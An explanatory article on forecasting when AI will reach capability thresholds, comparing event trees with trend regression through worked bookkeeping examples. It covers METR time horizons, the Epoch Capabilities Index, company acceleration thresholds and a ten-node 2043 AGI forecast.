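# Forecasting when AI will reach a capability threshold: event trees and trend regression

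## Two ways to forecast when AI will reach a capability threshold

A capability threshold is a specified level of AI ability that someone wants to forecast, such as the ability to finish a month-long programming project unaided or to do most of the research at the company that built the AI. Forecasters have two main methods for estimating when AI will reach a threshold. In an event tree, the forecaster lays out the branching events that must happen, or must not go wrong, before AI reaches the threshold, assigns each a probability and multiplies the probabilities. In a trend regression, the forecaster fits a curve to past measurements of AI and extends it to find the date when it reaches the threshold. Expert surveys and prediction markets also produce dates, but they collect people's judgments and don't specify how people reached those judgments.

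### Who needs a date

AI companies need to forecast when their models will reach capability thresholds because their safety rules depend on those thresholds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that requires stricter safeguards once a model has specific dangerous abilities. If a safeguard takes a year to build, the company has to forecast the threshold more than a year ahead.

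Such forecasts can also be part of complying with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models can meet some of their duties under the Act by signing the European Commission's voluntary code of practice. Signatories of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* commit to estimating when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached so far. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must state their assumptions.

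Government planners use forecasts more loosely. Sarma and colleagues advise them to prepare for a range of futures, as defence planners prepare for a war without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also advise planners to decide in advance which observations would make them revise their plans. One suggested trigger is an AI system that completes multiweek software projects on its own.

When a threshold is defined in words, people can disagree about whether AI has already crossed it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, published in November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Cotra judged that AI seemed to have already crossed Anthropic's threshold of "dramatic acceleration" in research. Forecasters therefore prefer thresholds stated as numbers on a scale.

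### What forecasters measure

The simplest scale measures an input, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Compute is easier to define than ability, but a fixed compute threshold does not keep the same position relative to the frontier. The experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's safety chapter cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the Act's threshold within a few years.

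Measuring ability itself requires a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks become less useful for forecasting as scores approach the maximum. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the best score rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% by 2024, close to the level of human experts. A curve through those scores must flatten near 100% whether or not AI keeps improving. Two newer scales stay useful for longer.

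A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates this for software tasks. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model runs.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale. It estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty from the results of models tested on several of them. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and a score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores.

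### One question, two answers

Suppose an accounting firm wants to know when AI will have a 64-hour time horizon on bookkeeping, meaning that a model succeeds half the time at jobs that take a human bookkeeper 64 hours. In July 2026 the best model has a horizon of four hours. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

A forecaster who builds an event tree first picks a deadline, say the end of 2029, and then lists what has to go right by then. Each event is a node, a point at which the future can go two or more ways. This tree has three:

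- Developers get enough chips and electricity to train much larger models: 0.8.
- Given the chips and power, researchers stop small errors from piling up over long jobs: 0.7.
- Given both of those, no derailment event intervenes, that is, no war, law, depression or similar shock that would stop or delay progress otherwise on course: 0.9.

The words "given" matter. A conditional probability is the probability of one event in the case where another has happened, written P(B | A) and read "the probability of B given A". For events A, B and C in that order,

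P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

Here the product is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504, so the forecaster gives the threshold about a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2029. The other branches account for the rest:

| What happens by the end of 2029 | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Too few chips or too little power | 0.2 | 0.200 |
| Enough chips and power, but errors still pile up | 0.8 × 0.3 | 0.240 |
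| Chips, power and reliable models, then a derailment event | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1 | 0.056 |
| AI reaches the threshold | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 | 0.504 |

A forecaster can easily enter an overall probability at a node that needs a conditional one. Without the chips, researchers could run fewer experiments, and the forecaster might give them only a 0.2 chance of fixing the error problem. Their overall chance of fixing it is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. The node needs the 0.7, because it applies only if the chips have arrived. Using 0.6 instead lowers the final figure from 50% to 43%.

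A colleague at the same firm instead looks up past measurements. The best model's bookkeeping horizon was half an hour in January 2025, one hour that July, two hours in January 2026 and four hours in July 2026. The horizon's doubling time, or how long it takes to double, is six months. On an ordinary chart these points make a curve that bends upward, because each doubling adds more hours than the one before. On a logarithmic scale equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from 32 to 64, and the points fall on a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic chart therefore indicates exponential progress, as the journalist Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

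The date at which the line reaches the threshold is the crossing date:

crossing date = latest date + doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ latest value).

The threshold is 16 times the latest value, and log₂ 16 = 4, so the horizon must double four more times. At six months per doubling, that takes two years and puts the crossing date at July 2028. Real measurements scatter around the trend line, which makes its slope uncertain. If the colleague is 80% confident that the doubling time is between five and eight months, the four doublings take 20 to 32 months, and the 80% interval for the crossing date runs from March 2028 to March 2029.

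The tree gives a probability by a date, and the regression gives a date with an interval. To get a date from the tree, the forecaster can recalculate it for several deadlines and find the one at which the probability passes 50%, which here is the end of 2029. To get a probability from the regression, the colleague can calculate how much of the distribution falls before the deadline. If the probability outside the 80% interval is split evenly between its two ends, more than 90% of the distribution falls before the end of 2029.

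The firm now has forecasts of 50% from one employee and over 90% from the other, and neither made an arithmetic mistake. The colleague's interval accounts only for error in the measured slope, not for events such as a war over chip factories. The tree includes the possibility of war but doesn't use the fact that the horizon doubled three times in eighteen months.

The same arithmetic applies to real scales. For its software tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days among models released since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. ECI needs no logarithm because its points already behave like steps on a logarithmic scale. When the index came out, Epoch AI found that a gain of five points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper on which the index is based, reports that estimated ability rises linearly over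 time, even though the method doesn't use dates or compute.

### Where the methods come from

Event trees of this kind come from nuclear engineering. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident. Plants had not run long enough for anyone to estimate the probability of rare accidents by counting them. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen proposed to calculate the odds of countless chains of component failures and add them up, which nobody had done before for a whole plant.

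One of the study's appendices, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), explains how to draw a tree. Its example begins with a broken coolant pipe. Five safety functions follow in roughly chronological order, from shutting down the reactor to keeping the containment building intact, and at each the line splits upward for success and downward for failure. Five two-way splits make 2^5 = 32 accident sequences. The analysts then removed the sequences that made no physical sense. If the emergency cooling fails in the first minutes, for instance, the core melts whether or not the later cooling works. In one version, this left 12 of the 32 sequences. If one function's failure would disable others, the analysts put it early in the tree. They also warned against assuming from a tree's form that its events are independent.

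The engineers adapted event trees from the decision trees used in business analysis. They changed the name because reactor safety systems are largely automatic, so an accident involves few decisions. An AI forecaster who uses an event tree adds decisions back in, since investment, regulation and war all depend on what people choose. The engineers estimated most of their branch probabilities by breaking each safety system into its parts and working up from the ways those parts could fail, but nobody has comparable records for a branch such as "researchers fix the error problem".

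Even with that advantage, the reactor study drew severe criticism. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own short history, the criticism led the Commission to disavow the executive summary, and the study seemed headed for irrelevance until a major reactor accident made it relevant again.

Moore's law is an earlier and more famous example of trend extrapolation in technology. Gordon Moore, later a cofounder of Intel, noticed that the density of components on a computer chip was doubling roughly every year and predicted that this would continue. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, the observation held up for more than 50 years, and METR's time-horizon chart is its successor in the AI boom. Between the two, forecasters tracked compute. Sarma and colleagues report that the training compute of frontier models has grown roughly four to six times a year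 since 2010, which is a doubling every five to six months. They cite Moore's law as support for trend extrapolation, along with scaling laws, the measured relationships by which a model's error rate falls predictably as its developers add compute and data.

### What the two sides dispute

Trend fitters object that a tree's probabilities are guesses. The 0.7 in the bookkeeping example isn't based on any observed frequency, and the same forecaster could have written 0.5 on another day. Multiplying the guesses makes the problem worse. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) use a ten-step tree that gives 0.4%, and they concede that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Tree builders answer that the guesses are at least visible, so a reader who disagrees with one can change it and see how the total changes.

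People who build event trees object that extending a curve assumes that whatever drove it will persist. Anthropic's recent progress is an example of the problem. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in the company's own development work and ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause. A straight line through the earlier period would have put the next crossing dates too late. A tree that lists only necessary steps and possible derailments would also have missed the speed-up, because it has no branch for faster progress.

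Trend fitters also make guesses, though less visible ones, such as which year to start from. METR found a doubling time of 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Four doublings would take about 26 months at the slowest of these rates and 12 months at the fastest.

Trend regression also depends on the link between the scale and the capability people care about. Holden Karnofsky, an early writer on AI timelines, considers extending a long-running trend one of the better ways to make a forecast. He compares it to watching water warm from 70° to 150° Fahrenheit and predicting that it will boil at 212°, even though no bubbles have appeared. But in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, he says experts would fiercely dispute any choice of vertical axis for AI. Time horizons and ECI, which were developed later, supply an axis,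 but nobody knows which value on it corresponds to the capability people care about. METR itself says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs, partly because its test tasks are much cleaner than most paid work.

### The order of work

A forecaster who wants to use both methods can take the steps in this order:

1. State the threshold as a value on a named scale, with a rule for deciding when a model has reached it.
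2. Build the event tree, putting the nodes in order and giving each a conditional probability.
3. Check the tree for common errors, such as missing routes to the threshold.
4. Fit a trend to past measurements and read off the crossing date with its interval.
5. Test whether the trend has been stable enough to extend, both in benchmark scores and in the compute behind them.
6. Estimate how government action and company decisions could move the date.
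7. Combine the methods, fitting a separate trend for each branch on which progress would run at a different speed.
8. Write the forecast down and score it against what happens.

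## Choosing the threshold and the measurement

A forecaster starts by writing down a target that people can later agree AI has met, and by choosing a series of past measurements that leads towards it. The targets clients care about often lack such a series. A client may want to know when AI can replace its accountants, for example, but nobody has measured earlier models against that target. The well-measured series mostly cover short, tidy tasks.

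### Four kinds of threshold

A training compute threshold, such as the 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act, is a weak guide to ability because better algorithms get the same performance from fewer operations. Training compute has also become hard to observe. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public record on 62 AI systems and found no estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed systems (those whose developers don't release the model itself). Those 19 include every closed system in the sample from 2026.

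A threshold can be a level on a benchmark or time-horizon scale, such as the accounting firm's 64-hour bookkeeping horizon. This kind of threshold measures ability, and a test soon after a model's release can show whether the model has reached it. However, it covers only tasks like those in the test, and it works only while the test still has tasks that models fail.

Under an economic test, AI reaches the threshold when it does nearly all work at or below the cost of a human. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use a target like this for their ten-step tree. This kind of target comes closest to what most people mean by transformative AI, but no series of measurements tracks progress towards it, so forecasters tend to rely on judgment, which depends heavily on how the question is worded. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about two such targets.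 They defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour as the point when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. The median date was 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. Both questions were about what is feasible, not what employers would adopt, so the 69-year gap can't reflect a real delay between the two events. A forecaster who uses a survey date should therefore quote the question with it.

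A threshold can also be a rate of progress. The forecaster then asks when AI will begin to improve at some multiple of its earlier speed. Anthropic and OpenAI both use thresholds like this for AI that speeds up AI research.

### A threshold defined against a trend

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's threshold from the April 2026 version of the company's safety policy. The threshold has two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress in AI capabilities at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. Second, it must be plausible that the doubling comes substantially from automated research or engineering, and not from extra staff, extra compute or a general rise in productivity.

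"Double" means two years of baseline progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, a baseline year triples both training compute and the efficiency of algorithms, for a ninefold scale-up. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold scale-up (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity might not achieve this, because twice the input doesn't necessarily give twice the progress.

This threshold is defined relative to a trend, so a forecaster has to fit the trend before locating the threshold. The baseline is how fast a company would have progressed without AI. Nobody can observe that once AI does much of the company's research, so the baseline has to come from an earlier period.

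OpenAI's threshold is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months. Google DeepMind's is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", with no number given. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for all three companies, met when a model causes progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. Three months at five times the trend gives 15 months of progress, and a year at Anthropic's double rate gives 24, each 12 months more than usual.

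They compute a company's rate of progress from its scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index:

rate = (latest score − earlier score) ÷ time between the two releases.

The earlier model is the company's previous best, or an older one if the previous best came out less than three months before. The baseline is the slope of the company's scores over a fixed past period, such as 2024. The period has to stay fixed because, if the baseline included new models, it would steepen as progress sped up, and the acceleration might never cross the threshold.

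Anterola and colleagues then apply the method to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. For the baseline they use the slope between two earlier Claude models:

| Interval | Points gained | Days | Points per year | Ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (baseline) | 16 | 357 | 16.4 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Mythos Preview | 16 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.66 |
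| Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview | 9 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.29 |

Mythos reached about 2.66 times the baseline, well short of five times. It scored 161 and would have needed about 175 to reach that threshold. The ratio is approximate because the baseline rests on two models and Anterola and colleagues extracted the scores from a PDF. If each baseline score were off by one point, the ratio could be anywhere from 2.4 to 3.0.

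All of those values are above two, the multiple in Anthropic's own threshold, although 134 days is a short time to judge a yearly rate from. If the pace held, whether the threshold had been reached would depend on the second condition, that AI caused the speed-up. According to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that its models had not reached the threshold. By the time they do, the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. METR has since attributed most of the speed-up to AI. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders can check the speed of progress from published scores, but they largely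 have to trust what they are told about its cause.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out METR's procedure, which has five steps:

1. METR writes tasks, each with instructions and a program that scores the result. Version 1.1 of the test has 228 tasks, mostly in software, which fall into 79 families of related tasks.
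2. Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times in all. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. For 29% of tasks it lacked valid timings and used an expert's figure.
3. Each AI attempts the tasks, usually several times each and without help. METR records success or failure and ignores how long the AI takes.
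4. For each AI, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. Large families count for less per task, so that thirty versions of one puzzle don't dominate.
5. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%.

If p is the probability of success on a task that takes a human time t, the curve is

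ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t.

Here α reflects the AI's ability and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so log₂ t = α ÷ β. Suppose the accounting firm's best model has α = 1.2 and β = 0.6 (also invented numbers), with t in hours. Then log₂ t = 2, which gives the four-hour horizon. At 80% success the left side is 1.39, and the horizon shrinks to about 48 minutes. In this example, a forecast that omits the success rate is ambiguous by a factor of about five.

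METR uses release dates only to plot the finished estimates, so its method doesn't assume the steady growth on its chart. The method does assume that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's data for 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line in log₂ t with a flexible curve, requiring only that longer tasks never be easier on average. The flexible curves predicted results on task families left out of the fitting better than the straight lines did, on all 12 measures they used.

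Task difficulty barely rises between task lengths of 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs almost in a straight line. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's chart. Most of the correction affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest models, so a forecast that starts from the latest horizon hardly changes, but one that takes its slope from the GPT-4 era could change more.

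In their reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. When they estimated each model's ability without converting it to minutes, and then rescaled it, the result matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on these tasks even where its units are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the rise in difficulty with task length could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than the current ones, and a straight line through the present data would not show this.

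They also found that 83% of sets of repeated attempts at a task were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. On tasks at its 50% time horizon, a model is therefore closer to reliably solving half and reliably failing the rest than to having an even chance on each. If it fails a task, it will often fail again when rerun.

### How ECI puts benchmarks on one scale

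METR can compare a weak model with a strong one because its tasks range from seconds to many hours. ECI gets a similar range by linking benchmarks that different people built at different times. The Rosetta Stone paper behind the index gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, and predicts

score = σ(steepness × (capability − difficulty)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores together.

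Models tested on more than one benchmark link those benchmarks to a common scale. Suppose two benchmarks both have a steepness of 1, and one model scores 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. Since σ(1) = 0.73 and σ(−1) = 0.27, the hard benchmark is two units harder. Now suppose a second model scores 50% on the easy benchmark and a third scores 50% on the hard one. The third model must be two units more capable than the second, even though the two were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI then stretches and shifts the scale so that its two reference models get their fixed scores.

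Anterola and colleagues chose ECI over time horizons because it can add harder benchmarks as models approach the maximum score on old ones. But its points are harder to interpret than hours of human work, as Nguyen and Fithian note. The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Anthropic computes its own version from a different selection, so its score of 161 for Mythos is not comparable with scores on Epoch AI's public scale.

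### When a series stops measuring the same thing

Lee explains that MMLU scores flatten at about 93% because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Time horizon estimates instead become very uncertain near the limit, because once a model solves most of the longest tasks, too few failures remain to show clearly where its success rate falls. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move such an estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

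Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that METR measured Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, the upper limit of what its tasks could measure, and cautioned that results in that range were noisy. A forecaster should treat this result as a lower bound, because entering it as exactly 16 hours flattens the trend and leaving it out drops the best model from the data.

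The ceiling is less of a problem at higher success rates, since Mythos's horizon at 80% was only about four hours. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus calls 50% a low bar and points out that nobody has data at 95% or 99%, success rates that many employers would want.

Longer tasks would raise the ceiling, but timing people on them is expensive. Lee calculates that one human timing of a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, and METR would have to find a programmer free for a month. METR extended the range in November 2026 with new evaluations, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). They include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task was to design a new AI evaluation,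 and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. Open-ended tasks make the test more relevant, but adding them partway through a series slightly changes what the series measures.

Costa measured how much an earlier revision had changed METR's scale, using the seven systems with results on both version 1.0 and version 1.1. Costa fitted a line to the paired results on a logarithmic scale, where a slope of 1 would mean that the new version had shifted every horizon by the same factor. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390, and it stayed between 1.126 and 1.275 when Costa left out any one system. Each doubling on the old version therefore appears as about 1.2 doublings on the new one, and a 16-fold gain becomes a 28-fold gain. A forecaster who joins old results to new ones without converting them would see an acceleration caused by the change of test.

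Costa calculates that a comparison of only seven systems would reliably detect only departures of about 25% from a slope of 1, and that detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 systems. The choice of scale can matter even more, because the same scores can look like a simple shift on one scale and a large distortion on another. For six systems tested on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, the slope was 0.976 on the log-odds scale used in logistic curves, 1.312 on raw percentages and 1.984 on logarithms of the percentages.

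Missing data create a different obstacle. Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from public records up to 12 August 2026 but concluded that the records couldn't support the analysis without strong extra assumptions. Training compute was available for 43 of the 62 systems, including all 35 with openly released weights. METR's time horizons were available for 26, all of them closed. Only seven systems had both, which leaves a forecaster just those seven for predicting time horizons from compute. The forecaster also can't treat the gaps as random, because developers choose what to disclose.

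The record also depends heavily on one source. Of the 71 quantitative events in the audit, mostly benchmark results, 52 (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme and only six from peer-reviewed publications. By a standard measure of concentration, the 16 sources were equivalent to 1.85 sources of equal size. Because those 52 results share one set of tasks and one scoring process, they can all be wrong in the same direction. Costa picked the systems for this analysis, so the percentages describe only the sample, and private company records may be more complete. The gap in compute data doesn't affect a forecaster who regresses time horizons on release dates, as the accounting firm's employee did.

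### Test tasks and real work

Even a consistent series may measure the wrong thing. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's tasks are too artificial to show much about how AI would perform in real jobs. A program can score every task, none involves working with other agents, and mistakes have consequences in only a few. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that horizons for mathematics were similar to those on its own tasks, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. In the same note, METR says it mostly writes tasks it expects models to master within a year or two, which could make its chart rise faster than performance on ordinary work.

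Company data now allow a more direct comparison. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, published by the writer Ramez Naam in November 2026, uses figures from OpenAI and Google on AI agents doing research tasks in-house. The agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible assignments and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from ECI scores were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Naam concludes that the charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening.

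Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist in the field may be up to ten times faster, as Naam acknowledges. Adjusting for this would leave a factor of about three at OpenAI. Naam also estimates the other side of the comparison indirectly, using a rule of thumb to convert ECI scores to time horizons.

A constant gap only delays the crossing date. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 22 months at METR's doubling time of 131 days. The growth rate matters more to a forecaster, and Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies.

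OpenAI's data look different at 50% success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through each month's two points gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, which is a doubling time of about five months, close to METR's 131 days. Each curve rests on only two points, so these estimates are rough, but they suggest that Naam can be right about 80% reliability while METR's trend roughly holds at 50%. A firm that needs reliable work should set its threshold at 80% and look for a series measured at 80%.

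Unlike scores on fixed tests, workplace figures can shift because the tasks change. OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The effect could be large, because agents succeeded on 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of those to write code for running finished models. The figures understate progress if researchers delegate harder work as models improve, and overstate it if researchers learn to avoid delegating what agents do badly.

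### What to write down

Costa ends with a list of what a dated forecast should report at minimum:

1. The target, the population of tasks or systems it covers, and the exact quantity the forecaster is estimating.
2. The benchmark and its version, any changes to its questions, and the formula that links one version to the next.
3. The exact model, the software and tools around it, the method of scoring, and how much computing the model may use per attempt.
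4. The observations that include both the predictor and the outcome, and how the forecaster handles missing ones.
5. Where the data come from, how far the sources depend on one another, and whether anyone independent has repeated the measurements.
6. A backtest with rules fixed in advance, which scores the method on later results or checks how often its intervals contain them.

The accounting firm's forecast of July 2028 covers little beyond the first item. It specifies a task length and a success rate, but not who timed the human bookkeepers, what software the model could use, or whether the July 2026 and January 2025 tests were the same.

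## Building an event tree

Building an event tree takes eight steps. Most of the work is estimating the conditional probabilities, but the earlier steps determine what those probabilities mean.

1. Fix the target and the date. Every probability in the tree refers to the same threshold and the same deadline, such as a 64-hour bookkeeping horizon by the end of 2029.
2. List the necessary events. For each candidate, ask whether AI could reach the threshold by the deadline without it. If so, it isn't a necessary event. List possible derailment events too.
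3. Add alternative routes. Wherever a node can fail, ask whether AI could still get there another way, and if it could, draw that branch.
4. Put the nodes in order, normally with causes before effects.
5. Estimate each conditional probability, imagining that everything earlier on the path has already happened.
6. Multiply the probabilities along each path.
7. Add up the paths that reach the threshold.
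8. Vary the inputs and see how far the total moves.

The multiplication in step 6 uses the chain rule. For a path made of events E₁ to Eₙ,

P(path) = P(E₁) × P(E₂ | E₁) × P(E₃ | E₁ and E₂) × … × P(Eₙ | E₁ and … and Eₙ₋₁).

If m paths reach the threshold, then

P(threshold by the deadline) = P(path 1) + P(path 2) + … + P(path m).

Simple addition is correct here because any two paths part at some node, so they can't both happen.

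The accounting firm's tree had only one successful path, which had a probability of 0.504. Suppose the forecaster now reconsiders the branch where errors still pile up over long jobs, and gives developers a 0.3 chance of working around the problem with a second program that checks the model's work. This new path has a probability of 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.065, which raises the total probability of success to 57%.

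If the conditional probabilities are right, the nodes can go in any order, since P(A) × P(B | A) = P(B) × P(A | B), but the order affects how hard those probabilities are to estimate. In a footnote to their 2043 forecast, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say it might make more sense to ask how likely chip production is to grow given that no war or depression intervenes, instead of the reverse. They put chip production first to keep the technical steps and the derailments in separate groups.

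Varying the inputs also makes a tree useful for decisions. Sarma and colleagues point out that officials learn little from a bare 20% chance of some event about whether a given policy would change it, and they recommend building forecasts around conditional questions. Forecasters can use an event tree to answer such questions if people control some of its nodes. If a government could guarantee the chips and power in the firm's tree, the first node would rise from 0.8 to 1 and the total from 57% to 71%.

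### From one deadline to a range of dates

A tree built for one deadline gives one probability. To get a full distribution over dates, the forecaster gives each node a waiting time, often by way of a yearly hazard rate, which is the probability that the event happens this year if it hasn't happened yet. With a constant hazard rate h,

P(event within t years) = 1 − (1 − h)^t.

A once-a-century disaster has h = 0.01, so it has an 18% chance of happening within 20 years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use this figure to argue that a 20-year forecast can't ignore such disasters. They also use the formula to extend short forecasts to longer periods. Six superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, gave a median 14% chance of a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan within five years. The formula converts this to about 3% a year, or 36% over 15 years.

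When one node can't begin until another is complete, their waiting times add up. The probability that both are complete by year n is the sum, over each year k in which the first might finish, of

P(first finishes in year k) × P(second finishes within the next n − k years).

Suppose two research problems each have a 50% chance of being solved in any year. The table compares solving them one after the other with working on both at once, then adds a derailment event that has a 3% chance each year of ending progress for good.

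| By the end of year | One after the other | Both at once | One after the other, with derailment risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 56% | 24% |
| 3 | 50% | 77% | 46% |
| 4 | 69% | 88% | 63% |
| 5 | 81% | 94% | 74% |

The last column levels off at about 89%, because in the other 11% of cases the derailment comes first. Most real derailments would delay progress rather than end it, and for those the forecaster adds the length of the delay to the arrival date. With more than a few nodes, it is easier to have a computer draw thousands of sets of random waiting times and count how often AI reaches the threshold by each date than to do the sums by hand.

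A constant hazard rate is convenient but often wrong. The chance of solving a research problem in a given year may rise as companies spend more on it, and a forecaster who expects that should use a rising rate.

### Transformative AGI by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered their forecast in a 2023 contest on artificial general intelligence (AGI) held by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Open Philanthropy defined AGI as AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work at human cost or less, and the contest's judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between roughly 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set the human cost at $25 an hour, including any robot body, and took the definition to mean that such systems must already be in use at scale. They call this "transformative AGI". Each probability in their tree assumes that the steps above it have succeeded.

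| Node | Probability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | Progress is promising, but nobody knows how to do it |
| AGIs learn faster than humans | 40% | People take decades to learn many skills, and AGIs won't have decades |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | Computing would have to become about 100,000 times cheaper relative to a human brain |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in bulk | 60% | Robots are far worse than human bodies, but improving |
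| Chip and power production grows massively | 46% | Easy if AGI needs little, nearly impossible if it needs a lot |
| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | Governments will probably act once jobs and security look threatened |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | Early AGIs might advise people to slow down |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | An invasion of Taiwan would cut off most AI chips, and AGI makes war likelier |
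| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | Natural and engineered outbreaks each carry a 5% risk of delay |
| Depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | There is a 10% chance of a depression, and half of depressions would cause a delay |

The product is 0.4%.

Some of these numbers are backed by much more analysis than others. The 60% for algorithms is a judgement informed by comparisons with walking robots, self-driving cars, AI radiology and the simulation of a worm with 302 neurons. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered all four far easier than AGI and noted that years of work had solved none of them. They say their numbers for regulation and AI-caused delay are guesses. The war node is itself a small tree, with a 40% chance of severe war and a 75% chance that such a war would delay AGI past the deadline, giving a 30% risk of delay from war.

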